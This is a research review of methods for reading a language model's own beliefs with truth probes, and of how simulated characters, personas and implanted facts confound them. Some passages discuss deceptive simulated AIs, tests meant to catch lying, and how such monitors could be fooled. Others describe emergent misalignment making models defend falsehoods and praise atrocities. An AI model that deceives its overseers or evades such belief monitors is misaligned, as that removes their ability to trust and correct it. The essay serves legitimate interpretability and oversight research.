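A network has a limited number of activations, but many people's beliefs might matter for predicting text. Superposition is the usual explanation of how features for all these beliefs could fit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions if only a few features are on at a time.

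A layer of Mistral-7B has 4,096 activations, so at most 4,096 directions can all be at right angles to one another. If directions can overlap slightly, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.1 between any two, a standard counting argument guarantees room for at least 28,000, and this number grows exponentially with the number of activations.

Two random directions in this space have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/64, so each active feature adds a little noise, called interference, to the reading of every other. If 100 other features are active, each at strength 1, the noise is about √100/64 ≈ 0.16, and a feature of strength 1 is still easy to read. If 10,000 are active, the noise is about 1.6, which is too much to read the feature reliably. A network could therefore have directions for the views of thousands of people, as long as any one text involves only a few of them.

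This makes many truth-like features possible, but researchers dispute how many there are in practice. The work on lookups also suggests that a network may not need a separate direction for each person. A mechanism that finds "the second character's drink" works for Carla, Alice or anyone else the prompt introduces. The network could then produce a feature for agreement with almost anyone without having stored one in advance.

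## Ways to remove the character or choose among candidate beliefs

To find a network's own view instead of a character's, researchers could try to delete the character's opinion from the activations before training a probe. They could also collect every truth-like feature and look for a way to choose among them. Researchers have tested deletion in experiments, but much of the work on choosing still consists of arguments.

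### Normalising one group at a time

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes sorting the contrast pairs into groups before normalising them:

1. Average the activations of the two halves of each pair.
2. Group the pairs whose averages lie close together. The researchers used HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups in advance.
3. Normalise each group separately, using its own averages instead of those of the whole dataset.
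4. Train CCS or the principal-component probe on the result.

The toy network from earlier shows how this can delete Alice's verdict. Its activations are $(a, b, t, 3ab, at)$, where $a$ is the appended answer, $b$ is her verdict and $t$ is the review's sentiment. Averaging the two halves of a pair cancels every term containing $a$ and leaves $(0, b, t, 0, 0)$.

Suppose the algorithm splits the pairs by $b$. In the group where Alice says "positive", the average positive half is $(1, 1, 0, 3, 0)$ and the average negative half is $(-1, 1, 0, -3, 0)$. Subtracting these leaves

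$$(0, 0, t, 0, t) \quad\text{and}\quad (0, 0, t, 0, -t),$$

and the difference between the halves is $(0, 0, 0, 0, 2t)$. The other group gives the same result. Within a group, agreement with Alice has the same value in every positive half, so the subtraction removes it along with the appended word.

But the sentiment is in the averages too, and nothing in the procedure stops the algorithm from splitting the pairs by $t$. The outcome depends entirely on the split:

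| Groups | What remains of the difference | What a probe returns |
|---|---|---|
| One group (ordinary normalisation) | $6b$ and $2t$ | Alice's verdict |
| Split by Alice's verdict | $2t$ | The review's sentiment |
| Split by sentiment | $6b$ | Alice's verdict |
| Split by both | Nothing | Nothing |

In the toy network as it stands, $b$ and $t$ are equally large in the averages, so the algorithm would probably find four groups and delete everything. The method works only if Alice's verdict stands out in the averages and the sentiment does not.

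The researchers assume that a pair's average contains no information about knowledge. They think this holds in practice but say it may need more investigation. Whether the appended answer is right, $at$, always cancels in the average, but the right answer itself, $t$, may not. If a network detects that a review is favourable while reading it, both halves of the pair could carry that information. This is a realistic worry because OpenAI's 2017 network had a single neuron that tracked whether an Amazon review was favourable.

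The character's opinion also has to be unrelated to the truth. If Alice were right about every review, splitting by her verdict would be the same as splitting by sentiment. If she were right about nine in ten, the variance of the sentiment difference would fall from 4 to 1.44. The experiments used random verdicts, so they didn't test the method on a character who is usually right.

### What the grouping achieved

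The researchers used cluster normalisation only for training. At test time they went back to the ordinary kind, because a new question needn't belong to any of the groups found in training. This is a demanding test, since Alice's verdict is back in the activations and the probe has to ignore it. These are the accuracies on the review's sentiment for Mistral-7B:

| Probe | Random word, ordinary | Random word, clustered | Alice's opinion, ordinary | Alice's opinion, clustered |
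|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |

With random words, the method clearly works. Both probes rose from chance to around 80%, though a probe trained with labels reached 94%.

The results with Alice are harder to interpret. CCS gained 21 points, while the principal component gained one. The researchers attribute the gain to removing her opinion, but only a few of the ordinary CCS probes had tracked it. Removing it can't explain most of the improvement, so the grouping must have helped CCS in some other way, perhaps by removing a distraction that nobody had identified.

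Across the six models in the study, clustering tended to help CCS when the prompt contained Alice's opinion, though less than it did with random words. The exception was Phi-2, where clustering made the probes worse, possibly because Phi-2 is less capable than the other models.

Canavan and colleagues later tried cluster normalisation on their mathematics problems with a professor's opinion, but it didn't appreciably improve either CCS or the principal component. This may be because "Banana" and Alice's "positive" recur across prompts, so the pairs that share them have similar averages, whereas the professor's answer changes from prompt to prompt, for example from 42 to 315. Without a shared word, the pairs in which the professor favours the first solution may not form a group.

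The method also made almost no difference on the Professor Smith prompts. With clustering, CCS scored 65%, 74% and 76% on the plain, literal and professor prompts, all within a point of its earlier scores. The principal component's scores didn't change. Clustering can only separate questions that differ from one another. Every question within a test came with the same instructions, so clustering can't remove a character who is present throughout a dataset.

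The researchers concede that their method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates. The film reviews also have this problem, because deleting Alice's verdict makes the probe more accurate about the sentiment, but the probe could then be detecting either the model's own judgement or its idea of what an ordinary reader would think.

### Burns's plan to list the candidates

Burns had anticipated that a consistency probe might return somebody else's view. In December 2022, Burns set out a plan for models that know more than people do, such as a future GPT that could predict news articles from their dates of publication. Such a model would presumably still represent what humans would say, and CCS might find that instead of what the model believes. The plan rests on four hypotheses:

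1. The model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find all of them. They could find one with CCS, then search for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the one they have, and so on.
3. One of these features is what the model itself believes.
4. Researchers can identify that feature without labels.

Burns imagined that the final choice would take one to three bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. Even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, didn't seem much worse.

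The list of candidate beliefs was expected to be short because few would be useful to the model. A model that reads a random question and answer might benefit from representing whether the answer is true and whether a human would think so. It would have little use for representing whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt asked about him.

That exception covers Alice, whose opinion is in the prompt, so the experiments with her don't refute the claim that a model *consistently* represents only a few truth-like features. But they make the plan harder to carry out, because whoever uses the probe has to be sure that no prompt contains somebody's opinion, and ordinary documents are full of opinions.

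Searching for uncorrelated features would work in the toy network. Alice's random verdicts are uncorrelated with the sentiment, so the search would find agreement with Alice and then agreement with the review. Real views overlap much more. If a model agrees with the human view on 90% of evenly balanced questions, the two views have a correlation of 0.8. A search that requires zero correlation would miss the model's view and find something closer to a record of where the two differ.

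Burns argues that the model's own belief would be among the candidate beliefs. Suppose a prompt contains several questions too hard for any human, each followed by the right answer. A good predictor should answer the next such question correctly too, so representing which answers are right would help it predict. Burns put the chance that superhuman models will represent truth in a readable way at 75–80%, mostly because researchers could prompt or train a model to do it. But this argument is about predicting a speaker, in this case one who knows as much as the model does, and it doesn't establish whether that speaker's belief is also the network's.

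### Testing for uncertainty and for lies

Suppose only two features remain on the list, one for the human view and one for the model's own. Burns suggested testing both on questions that only the model can answer. A simulated human should be unsure of the answers, so the feature for the human view should give outputs near 0.5. If one feature gives 0.52 and 0.47 on two such questions and the other gives 0.96 and 0.03, the second represents the model's view.

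One reader objected that people are often confident about things they get wrong, especially when they think they have all the relevant information. Burns replied that the researchers choose the questions, so they can stick to ones people have no real opinion about.

The uncertainty test can't rule out a simulated AI that knows the answers and lies about some of them, so Burns proposed a test for lies. If researchers have one feature for the model's belief and another for what a deceptive AI would say, they know that the deceptive AI lies wherever the two disagree, even if they don't know which feature is which. Burns hypothesized that lying has to be deliberate, so the representations behind the liar's answers should contain some sign of it. Researchers would try to predict the disagreements from the representations behind each feature, and the feature whose representations predict them better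 would be the liar's.

Burns offered this as a rough sketch and didn't explain how to tell which activations underlie which feature, given that both features come from one network. Also, being able to predict when the features disagree wouldn't show that anyone was lying. Two yes-or-no features disagree exactly when their exclusive-or is true, and Marks's probes could read every exclusive-or Marks checked, including meaningless ones.

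### Why the list might be long

Huben, who reviewed the CCS work soon after it came out, doubted that there would be only a few candidates. A model that is good at role play could represent hundreds of viewpoints, such as those of an anarcho-syndicalist and a liberal, each with superhuman knowledge. These viewpoints would disagree in complicated, overlapping ways, and the majority might be wrong.

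Huben also pointed to the error rate of CCS, which was 29% in the original work. Suppose two people's views differ on 5% of statements, and a separate probe for each view misreads it 29% of the time, with independent errors. The two probes would disagree on 42% of statements, but they would disagree on 41% even if both were reading the same view, so it would be hard to tell whether there are two views or one. (The 29% may overstate the misreading, since the models themselves may have been wrong in some of those cases.) Huben allowed that the model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal than the other viewpoints, but wanted to see an experiment.

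Farquhar and colleagues agree with Huben that the list of candidates would be long. They argue that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and that superposition could let it represent all of them. They also cite Fabien Roger, who constructed several different probes with low CCS loss and high accuracy. A search that continues until it finds no more good candidates may therefore take a long time.

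The DeepMind researchers' more serious objection is that some candidates would pass both of Burns's tests. A capable model can simulate experts who know more than any human. It may also simulate near-copies of itself that are wrong about a single point, because working out what would follow if one were wrong is a useful way to reason. In the table, "caught" means that the test would rule the candidate out if it worked as intended:

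| Candidate | Uncertainty test | Test for lies |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human | Caught | Not needed |
| Simulated AI that lies | Passes | Caught |
| Simulated honest expert | Passes | Passes |
| Near-copy that is wrong on one point | Passes | Passes |

The hardest case is a character whose beliefs nearly match the model's. If the two differ only on the question someone wants to ask, no test on other questions can tell them apart. Such a character could arise in practice, because asking a model whether a plan is safe may lead it to represent what the world would be like if the plan were unsafe.

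People also disagreed about how many directions could pass as truth-like. One reader of Burns's plan imagined a network with a separate activation for each of $d$ facts, equal to +1 when a text asserts the fact and −1 when it denies it. A probe that gives each activation a weight of +1 or −1 always produces opposite outputs for a statement and its negation. There are $2^d$ such probes, one for each way of calling the $d$ facts true or false. This construction is a version of Theorem 1 that linear probes can achieve.

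The reader thought such an encoding was unlikely, but expected real networks to store facts in groups, such as facts that Democrats accept and Republicans don't. A probe could then combine the groups in any way. Another reader replied that a network can't have exponentially many features, because it has too few parameters to compute them. Both can be right, because even if the network computes only a few dozen groups, combining them gives billions of directions with a low loss, which is what CCS searches for.

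The number of candidates matters because each reliable yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list. Choosing among $2^k$ candidates therefore takes at least $k$ answers, so ten would be enough for 1,024 candidates. If the candidates are all the combinations of $k$ groups of facts, the researchers need to know the truth about at least one fact in every group, which means labelling data.

The same discussion proposed a way to avoid choosing among candidate beliefs. To check whether an action is bad, one searches for *any* consistent probe that classifies it differently from obviously good actions. If there is none, the action is good according to every candidate view, including the model's own. The method would raise a false alarm whenever a simulated human wrongly objects, which may be acceptable when safety matters most. But the second theorem of Farquhar and colleagues shows that a probe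 with the same loss exists for any set of answers, so the search has to exclude contrived probes. The proposal relies on simplicity or salience to exclude them, and either criterion could also exclude the view that matters.

### Simplicity and stricter logic

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote a report on eliciting latent knowledge, was less worried about rival features. If a network represents truth very simply, for example as a single direction, a probe for it is much simpler than a probe that predicts which answers would look true to people. Stricter consistency checks could rule out the remaining alternatives. Christiano thought it more likely than not that truth would be simpler to read, at least for some time after models surpass humans.

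On this view, labels matter less than they seem to, because unsupervised methods work if the truth has a simple representation, and a labelled probe that favours simple solutions depends on much the same assumption. Christiano was more concerned about whether a superhuman model's knowledge would be connected to sentences in ordinary language at all.

Christiano's reply deals with a probe that has to calculate a convincing answer itself, and it helps less when the network has already calculated one. The probes that returned Alice's opinion were as simple as any truth probe, because the network had already combined her verdict with the appended answer. A probe could read a simulated expert's belief just as easily.

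One reader suggested a stricter check that tests implications. If a feature labels "P" and "if P, then Q" as true, it should also label "Q" as true. The reader expected the model's own beliefs to do best on such tests, because a model benefits less from resolving contradictions in views it only simulates.

Such checks would remove "Banana", since a word assigned to questions at random won't fit the logical implications between them. Farquhar and colleagues expect this too, but point out that a simulated person's beliefs have much the same logical structure as knowledge. The checks would therefore favour characters who reason well. They also doubt that a superintelligent system would have mostly coherent probabilities, because computing them even approximately is extremely demanding. If they are right, a careful character with opinions on a narrow subject could be more consistent than the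 network's own beliefs about everything.

None of these arguments is accompanied by a test on a model whose own view is independently known and that also simulates a character with a different view. When the DeepMind researchers polled themselves in 2023, they put the chance that CCS wouldn't be directly helpful for aligning AI at over 95%. They put it at 70% for unsupervised consistency methods in general.

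### Letting easy questions choose

Canavan and colleagues tested a version of Burns's plan that allows some labels. They assumed that researchers have unlabelled examples of the hard task they care about and labelled examples of a much easier one, in this case statements about which of two numbers is larger. They aimed to find candidate features in the hard examples, then use the easy ones to exclude the wrong candidates.

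They tried two ways of combining these. One trains a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard examples and an ordinary labelled loss on the easy ones. The other is an ensemble that takes a weighted sum of the scores from 128 or 256 probes. These probes are either random directions or the leading principal components of the pair differences.

The weights depend on how well each probe does on the easy examples. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each weight is proportional to

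$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\text{AUROC} - 0.5}{0.1}\right).$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets a weight of $e^4 \approx 55$, compared with 1 for a probe at chance. But the ensemble still sums all the probes instead of choosing the best one, so if one probe out of 128 reaches 0.9 and the rest are at chance, the good probe has only 30% of the total weight.

Another version of the ensemble uses no labels. It adds the probes one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples. This relies on the truth being what most candidates have in common, which Huben doubted.

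No method was reliably robust, but on the PolitiFact claims, only the ensembles of principal components followed factual correctness more than political leaning. This is the best result so far in favor of collecting many candidates, and it suggests that a feature for factual correctness was present but less prominent than another feature.

The success didn't carry over to a collection of comments from news sites, each labelled for several kinds of incivility. When the question in the prompt was whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method, including the principal-component ensembles, gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, which uses no probe. In this method, the model labels some examples, those labels go into the next prompt as if they were correct, and the process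 repeats.

Labels for easy questions also have a more basic limit, which these datasets don't test. If the hard examples contain a competent character's view, the labels can't distinguish it from the network's own, because Alice, Professor Smith and a simulated superhuman expert would all answer the easy questions correctly. The labels can still exclude a feature for political leaning, which has nothing to do with which number is larger.

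### Rare cases and questions without answers

The same study tested two other conditions that matter for choosing a belief. The first is an unbalanced training set. Normalisation should remove the truth signal if all the training examples have the same label, as in the earlier example of all-favourable reviews. On the mathematics problems, CCS and principal-component probes did much worse when every training solution was correct, as expected, but about as well as usual, or better, when every one was wrong. This surprised Canavan and colleagues, who don't explain it.

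They also used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which ended in downloading and running malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the unsupervised probes had an AUROC of at most 0.75. A probe trained only on the number comparisons reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but 0.67 with the 8-billion version. However, a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could have scored above chance by detecting that model's style.

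In a shorter account of the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues add that the unsupervised methods did poorly on the commands even with balanced training data. They partly attribute this to answer length, another salient feature unrelated to the truth.

The other condition bears directly on Burns's uncertainty test, which needs a probe to give outputs near 0.5 when there is nothing to be confident about. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give confident scores to the solutions and middling scores to the political claims. Let $G$ be the scores for mathematics, $P$ the scores for politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ their averages. The researchers measured relative confidence as

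$$\frac{\tfrac12\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}.$$

This is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same average and variance, and 91% if the political scores have a tenth of the variance. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well (AUROC above 0.8).

The methods failed in different ways. Some of the unsupervised methods, including CCS, had mainly learned to distinguish mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct, as one would expect if it had converged on one group's opinions.

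These results don't rule out the uncertainty test, because a model might have a definite opinion on gun laws, and Burns wanted questions on which the simulated human has no definite opinion. But they show that these methods can give a confident output even when no one, real or simulated, knows the answer. Canavan and colleagues also warn that such failures may go unnoticed. Someone who uses a probe to catch an AI breaking the law in ways that people can't see has no labelled cases from that setting to check the probe against.

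## What labelled truth probes show when a model speaks as someone else

The labels used to train a truth probe steer it away from features such as Alice's random opinion, which matches the right answer only half the time. But a good model usually gives the right answer to easy questions, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either the right answer or the answer the model is about to give. To tell which, researchers need a model that can work out the right answer but gives a different one.

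### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models of this kind by fine-tuning (further training) eight language models with up to 12 billion parameters on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, one set at a time. The training taught the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. For example, Bob puts a city in the Northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

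The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice, where the right answer and the model's answer coincide, and tested them on prompts with Bob, where the two often differ. They measured success as

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}},$$

where the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the score of one trained to give Bob's answers in his. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The same method scored 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75%.

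These results depend on the layer. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe reached 95% of the best layer's margin over chance on Alice's prompts. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, they would use the first layer to reach 0.88. The rule needs no data from Bob, which matters because someone who distrusts a model doesn't know where it errs. But the researchers had already seen how the layers behaved with Bob when they proposed the rule.

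Consistency probes trained only on Alice's easy questions rarely matched Bob's answers. CCS and the principal-component probe each recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions. Training on all the prompts, including Bob's, reduced this to 15% for CCS and 36% for the principal-component probe. The film-review probes failed in a similar way after training on prompts that included Alice's opinion.

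Several of the question sets are oddly worded, asking "Does Bob think that" a certain city is in the Northern hemisphere. Taken literally, the right answer is whatever Bob thinks, but the best probe recovered 92% of the gap towards the geographical fact on these questions. It seems to have found something about the city rather than the model's output or the literal answer.

Bob is an easier test, though, than a character with a whole outlook on the world. He has only one strange habit in each model, and most of the experiments taught it by a method that changes the weights very little, so it isn't surprising that the knowledge behind the right answers survived. Fine-tuning all the weights gave slightly worse results, an average of 53% across the probing methods compared with 56%.

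### Fifteen people from the past

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 personas. Ten were historical figures, among them Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

For every persona, the experiment compared 120 false claims the character would have accepted with 120 claims on similar topics that were just as false but that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves". A probe that responds only to truth should treat both kinds of claim alike, whoever the model is playing.

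The researchers changed the models in five ways:

- **Prompting:** a system prompt describes the person's identity, era, manner and limits of knowledge.
- **Biographical facts:** the prompt contains up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, without the name.
- **Role-play fine-tuning:** the model trains on 300 answers written in character.
- **Character training:** the model learns to answer in line with a short account of the person's voice and worldview, then trains on the character's descriptions of itself.
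- **Emergent misalignment:** the model trains on bad medical advice and becomes harmful on unrelated subjects too. No historical person is involved.

Prompting and role-play fine-tuning made the models identify as the person almost every time. The biographical facts did so only about half the time, and worked best for the more famous people.

The researchers trained a truth probe on 1,600 simple statements and rescaled its output so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. For the methods that change a model's weights, they trained a new probe on the changed model.

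They also tested how the models behaved. In one test, the model has just asserted a false claim and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, the user asks a question whose answer depends on the claim. These are the results for Llama:

| | Movement towards "true" | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
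| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe results on Qwen were in the same order but smaller, at +0.04, +0.089 and +0.15.

After role-play fine-tuning, Llama asserted Darwin's errors fluently but gave them up easily under pressure. It often stayed in character when it retracted them, so a retraction didn't mean that the role-play had broken down. When the claims were true and accepted in the persona's time, it stood by them in 65% of cases, so it wasn't giving up every claim under pressure.

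The rows of the table are less comparable than they look because they use different measures. The +0.05 is the movement of the falsehoods that the persona believed. The +0.124 is that movement minus the movement of the falsehoods the persona rejected, and it comes from layer 30. At that layer in Llama, a probe trained on plain text was no better than chance on statements in chat format, while at layer 56 it had an AUROC of 0.92, so the layer 56 figures are more trustworthy. At layer 56, the difference between believed and rejected falsehoods was +0.201 for character training and within 0.04 of zero for role-play fine-tuning, which leaves the two methods in the same order as in the table.

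The figure for emergent misalignment needs more caution because it averages only the two categories out of 13 that moved most, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The average movement across all 13 was about 0.11, and false statements about ordinary facts moved by 0.01. The behavioural percentages, however, cover all 13 categories, and the misaligned models also defended false statements about ordinary facts at high rates, although the probe still placed those statements among the false ones. A statement that some dictator was a visionary leader also expresses approval as much as fact, so its movement towards "true" may partly be a change in what the model approves of.

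### How a small movement goes with a large gap

Sturgeon and colleagues also report a gap of +0.93 between the two kinds of falsehood after role-play fine-tuning, nearly 19 times the +0.05. The figures differ partly because the gap is measured in raw probe output, before the rescaling that puts false at 0 and true at 1. More importantly, the gap is the difference between how far the two kinds moved, so it can be large even if the claims that the persona believed did not move.

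The raw changes at layer 30 show the pattern:

| Statements | Prompting | Role-play fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| False now, believed then | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| False now, rejected then | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| True now, accepted then | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| Simple truths of any era | −2.38 | −2.55 |

For role-play fine-tuning, the gap at layer 30 is −0.07 − (−1.67) = 1.60. It comes from a drop in the probe's output for falsehoods Darwin would have rejected, not from a movement towards "true" for those he would have accepted, which hardly changed. The output dropped even for simple truths, which suggests a general shift unrelated to belief. Layer 30 is a poor place to read absolute values, but Sturgeon and colleagues found the same pattern in later layers.

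So the persona does affect the activations, and the gap was positive for all 15 personas with both of these methods. But on Llama, much of the effect doesn't require the right persona. The gap at layer 30 was +0.88 with biographical facts about the person, +0.67 with facts about the other personas, and +0.33 with neutral facts about things like Antarctica. On Qwen, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

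The network also appears to represent what people of the era believed separately from what is true. A probe trained to distinguish the falsehoods they believed from the ones they rejected was 95% accurate, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction. If this is a representation of the era's opinion, labels can separate that opinion from the truth, while the consistency probes failed to separate Alice's opinion from the truth. However, the probe may only be distinguishing well-known abandoned theories from errors that a language model generated for the experiment.

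If a persona had replaced the model's own view, the probe should also score modern truths, such as germ theory, lower when the model plays someone who lived before their discovery. Prompting, biographical facts and role-play fine-tuning had no significant effect of this kind. Character training on Llama did, lowering the scores of truths rejected in the character's era by 0.146 relative to those accepted then. The character-trained model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

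But the fall appeared only with the retrained probe. That probe's direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.40 with the original's, so it could be measuring a somewhat different feature. The effect of character training on believed falsehoods is better supported, since it was positive with either probe, but its size depends heavily on the method. At layer 56 it was 0.04 with the original probe, 0.20 with the retrained one, and 0.39 with the original direction rescaled to the new model's averages.

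### False facts that a prompt argues for

Playing Darwin involves thousands of beliefs that the prompt never mentions. In other studies, researchers try to convince a model of a single false claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.3 70B in *Believe It or Not*. One of their claims was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They compared a persuasive system prompt with fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treat the claim as true. To judge how deeply the model believed the claim, they checked whether it used the claim in related tasks, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for true statements.

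With both methods, an ordinary truth probe classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false for most claims, though not the most absurd ones. But in a debate with another model, the prompted models often abandoned their claims after a few objections, including some claims the probe had classified as true. The models trained on documents usually held on to theirs.

This seems to conflict with the finding that prompting a model to be Darwin barely changes what it represents as true. The most likely explanation is the content of the prompts. Slocum and colleagues used the most convincing of 20 prompts written to argue for the claim they were testing, whereas the Darwin prompt describes a Victorian naturalist and contains no argument for the aether. Slocum and colleagues also placed the statements in the assistant's turn, while Sturgeon and colleagues placed theirs in the user's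 turn. But when Sturgeon and colleagues rescored their statements in the assistant's turn, they got much the same results.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, added 20 that they hadn't implanted, and looked for any probe direction that separated true from false, including on a subject left out of the training. These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. This doesn't show that the model disbelieves the claims the probes identified, because the probes may have picked up on words expressing surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text.

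In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) got a different result for prompting by using a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates middle-layer activations into the words they make more likely. Words such as "false" and "wrong" came up much more strongly when Qwen3-8B processed an answer that relied on a false fact in the prompt than when the prompt contained no fact. By this measure, the model did represent the claim as false.

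They then used documents about roughly 10,000 invented facts to train a model to accept whatever fact appears inside a special tag. When the tag contained a new false fact, words signalling disbelief came up in the model's activations no more often than for true facts. But when challenged, this model gave up the claim more often than a model trained on documents about that one fact. Evidently, a belief may not be firm even when the activations show no disbelief.

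### Truth directions that move with the conversation

Arguments in a long conversation can also lead a model to take a position. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a probe on general yes-or-no questions and read Gemma 3 27B's activations at the answer word. When a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the probe's output also reversed. The probe may have been tracking the answer expected of the model, so they added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data to rule that out.

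The improved probe still reversed on some subjects. The researchers replayed conversations in which an assistant comes to describe itself as conscious, or praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe continued to separate right from wrong answers about general science, but it tended to rank wrong answers higher on questions about the subject of the conversation. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 78% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

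In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's output swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence that the representations follow the role the model is playing, and they doubt that its underlying beliefs change. The chakra conversation is better evidence than the ones about consciousness, because nobody can say with confidence which answers about a model's consciousness are right.

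Together with the work on implanted facts, this suggests that a truth probe's output shifts when the context contains arguments for a claim, but barely changes when the context only establishes who is speaking. This is a guess from a handful of studies on different models. It would explain why 15 personas had so little effect on the probe's output while one conversation about chakras reversed it.

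Schouten and colleagues looked for a layer unaffected by context. In Llama-2-7b, at every layer where a probe trained without premises beat chance on their science questions, the probe also seemed to respond to added premises. Mallen and colleagues did find that probes on middle layers were unaffected by Bob's name, but unlike a premise, a name gives no evidence about the answer. Instruction training seemed to make OLMo-7B more likely to treat an earlier assertion as true even when it conflicted with the model's own evaluation of it.

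Context can change the truth direction itself as well as a statement's position along it. *How Context Shapes Truth* found that relevant context rotated the direction in larger models, while in smaller ones it mainly changed the direction's length. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which tested probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction, reports that general truth directions coexist with domain-specific ones. A probe trained on facts about cities may therefore be the wrong one for testing whether a model represents Darwin's theories as true.

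### Whose truth the labels record

If a probe keeps tracking the truth while a model plays Darwin, it could be following the facts, today's informed consensus or the network's own view (if it has one). The labels record what well-informed people accept today, and on statements such as "Paris is in France" all three agree, so training can't separate them. The result therefore doesn't establish that the network's own view persists underneath the role.

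A feature that represents what most informed authors would say could pass the tests with Bob and the historical personas. Such a feature would help a network predict its training text, since informed authors wrote much of it. It would also be stable under role-play, because what a modern physicist would write about the aether doesn't change when the model speaks as Darwin.

Researchers who build truth probes acknowledge the problem. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) says its probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) says it is a flawed assumption that the labels accurately reflect what the model knows. It adds that a model may have no view on some statements, such as those about things absent from its training data, but a probe with only two labels has to call them true or false.

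Implanting beliefs in a model seems to be a way to separate its own view from what most people accept. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction on Qwen3-32B, froze it, and applied it to 15 versions of the model fine-tuned on conflicting accounts of the world. If the direction tracks what a version believes, negating that version's own account should lower the score, and negating an account it rejects should raise it. This happened in all 12 cases that could be tested, so the direction doesn't just reflect a fixed list of accepted facts.

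The probe could still reflect the consensus as the network represents it. Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents include textbooks, news articles and academic papers. A model trained on thousands of them learns both that cakes bake at 450°F and that informed authors say so. The two representations should change together, so the output of a probe for either one would change too.

Emergent misalignment is harder to explain if the feature represents informed opinion. Training on bad medical advice gives a model no information about what historians write, yet the probe's output changed most on denials of historical atrocities. This doesn't show that the feature represents the network's own view, because the training may have changed the assistant character instead, as one would expect if assistants are personas that the model has learned to select.

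A model trained on text with a different consensus would help. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on text from before 1913. One could train a probe on facts that people accepted then and still accept, and apply it to claims about the aether. If the probe classified them as true, it would be following the model's training text instead of today's opinion. Nobody appears to have tried this.

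Even that result wouldn't separate the views of writers in 1913 from the network's own, because the network learned from those writers. A test that could separate them needs a question that the writers got wrong and the network can work out for itself. In 1873 William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places, and nobody noticed until the 1940s that the digits were wrong from the 528th onwards. A model trained only on books from before that discovery, but able to calculate π for itself, would have grounds to disagree with all of them. A probe for the consensus should classify Shanks's 528th digit as true, while a probe for the network's own conclusion should classify it as false.

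## Whether the network has a view of its own to find

Every method described so far assumes that a network has a view of its own, which a good enough probe could find. There is an argument that a network trained to predict text has no such view:

1. To predict text by many authors, the network represents many sets of beliefs.
2. Nothing in its training marks one of these sets as the network's own.
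3. Without such a mark, there is no fact about which set is the network's own.

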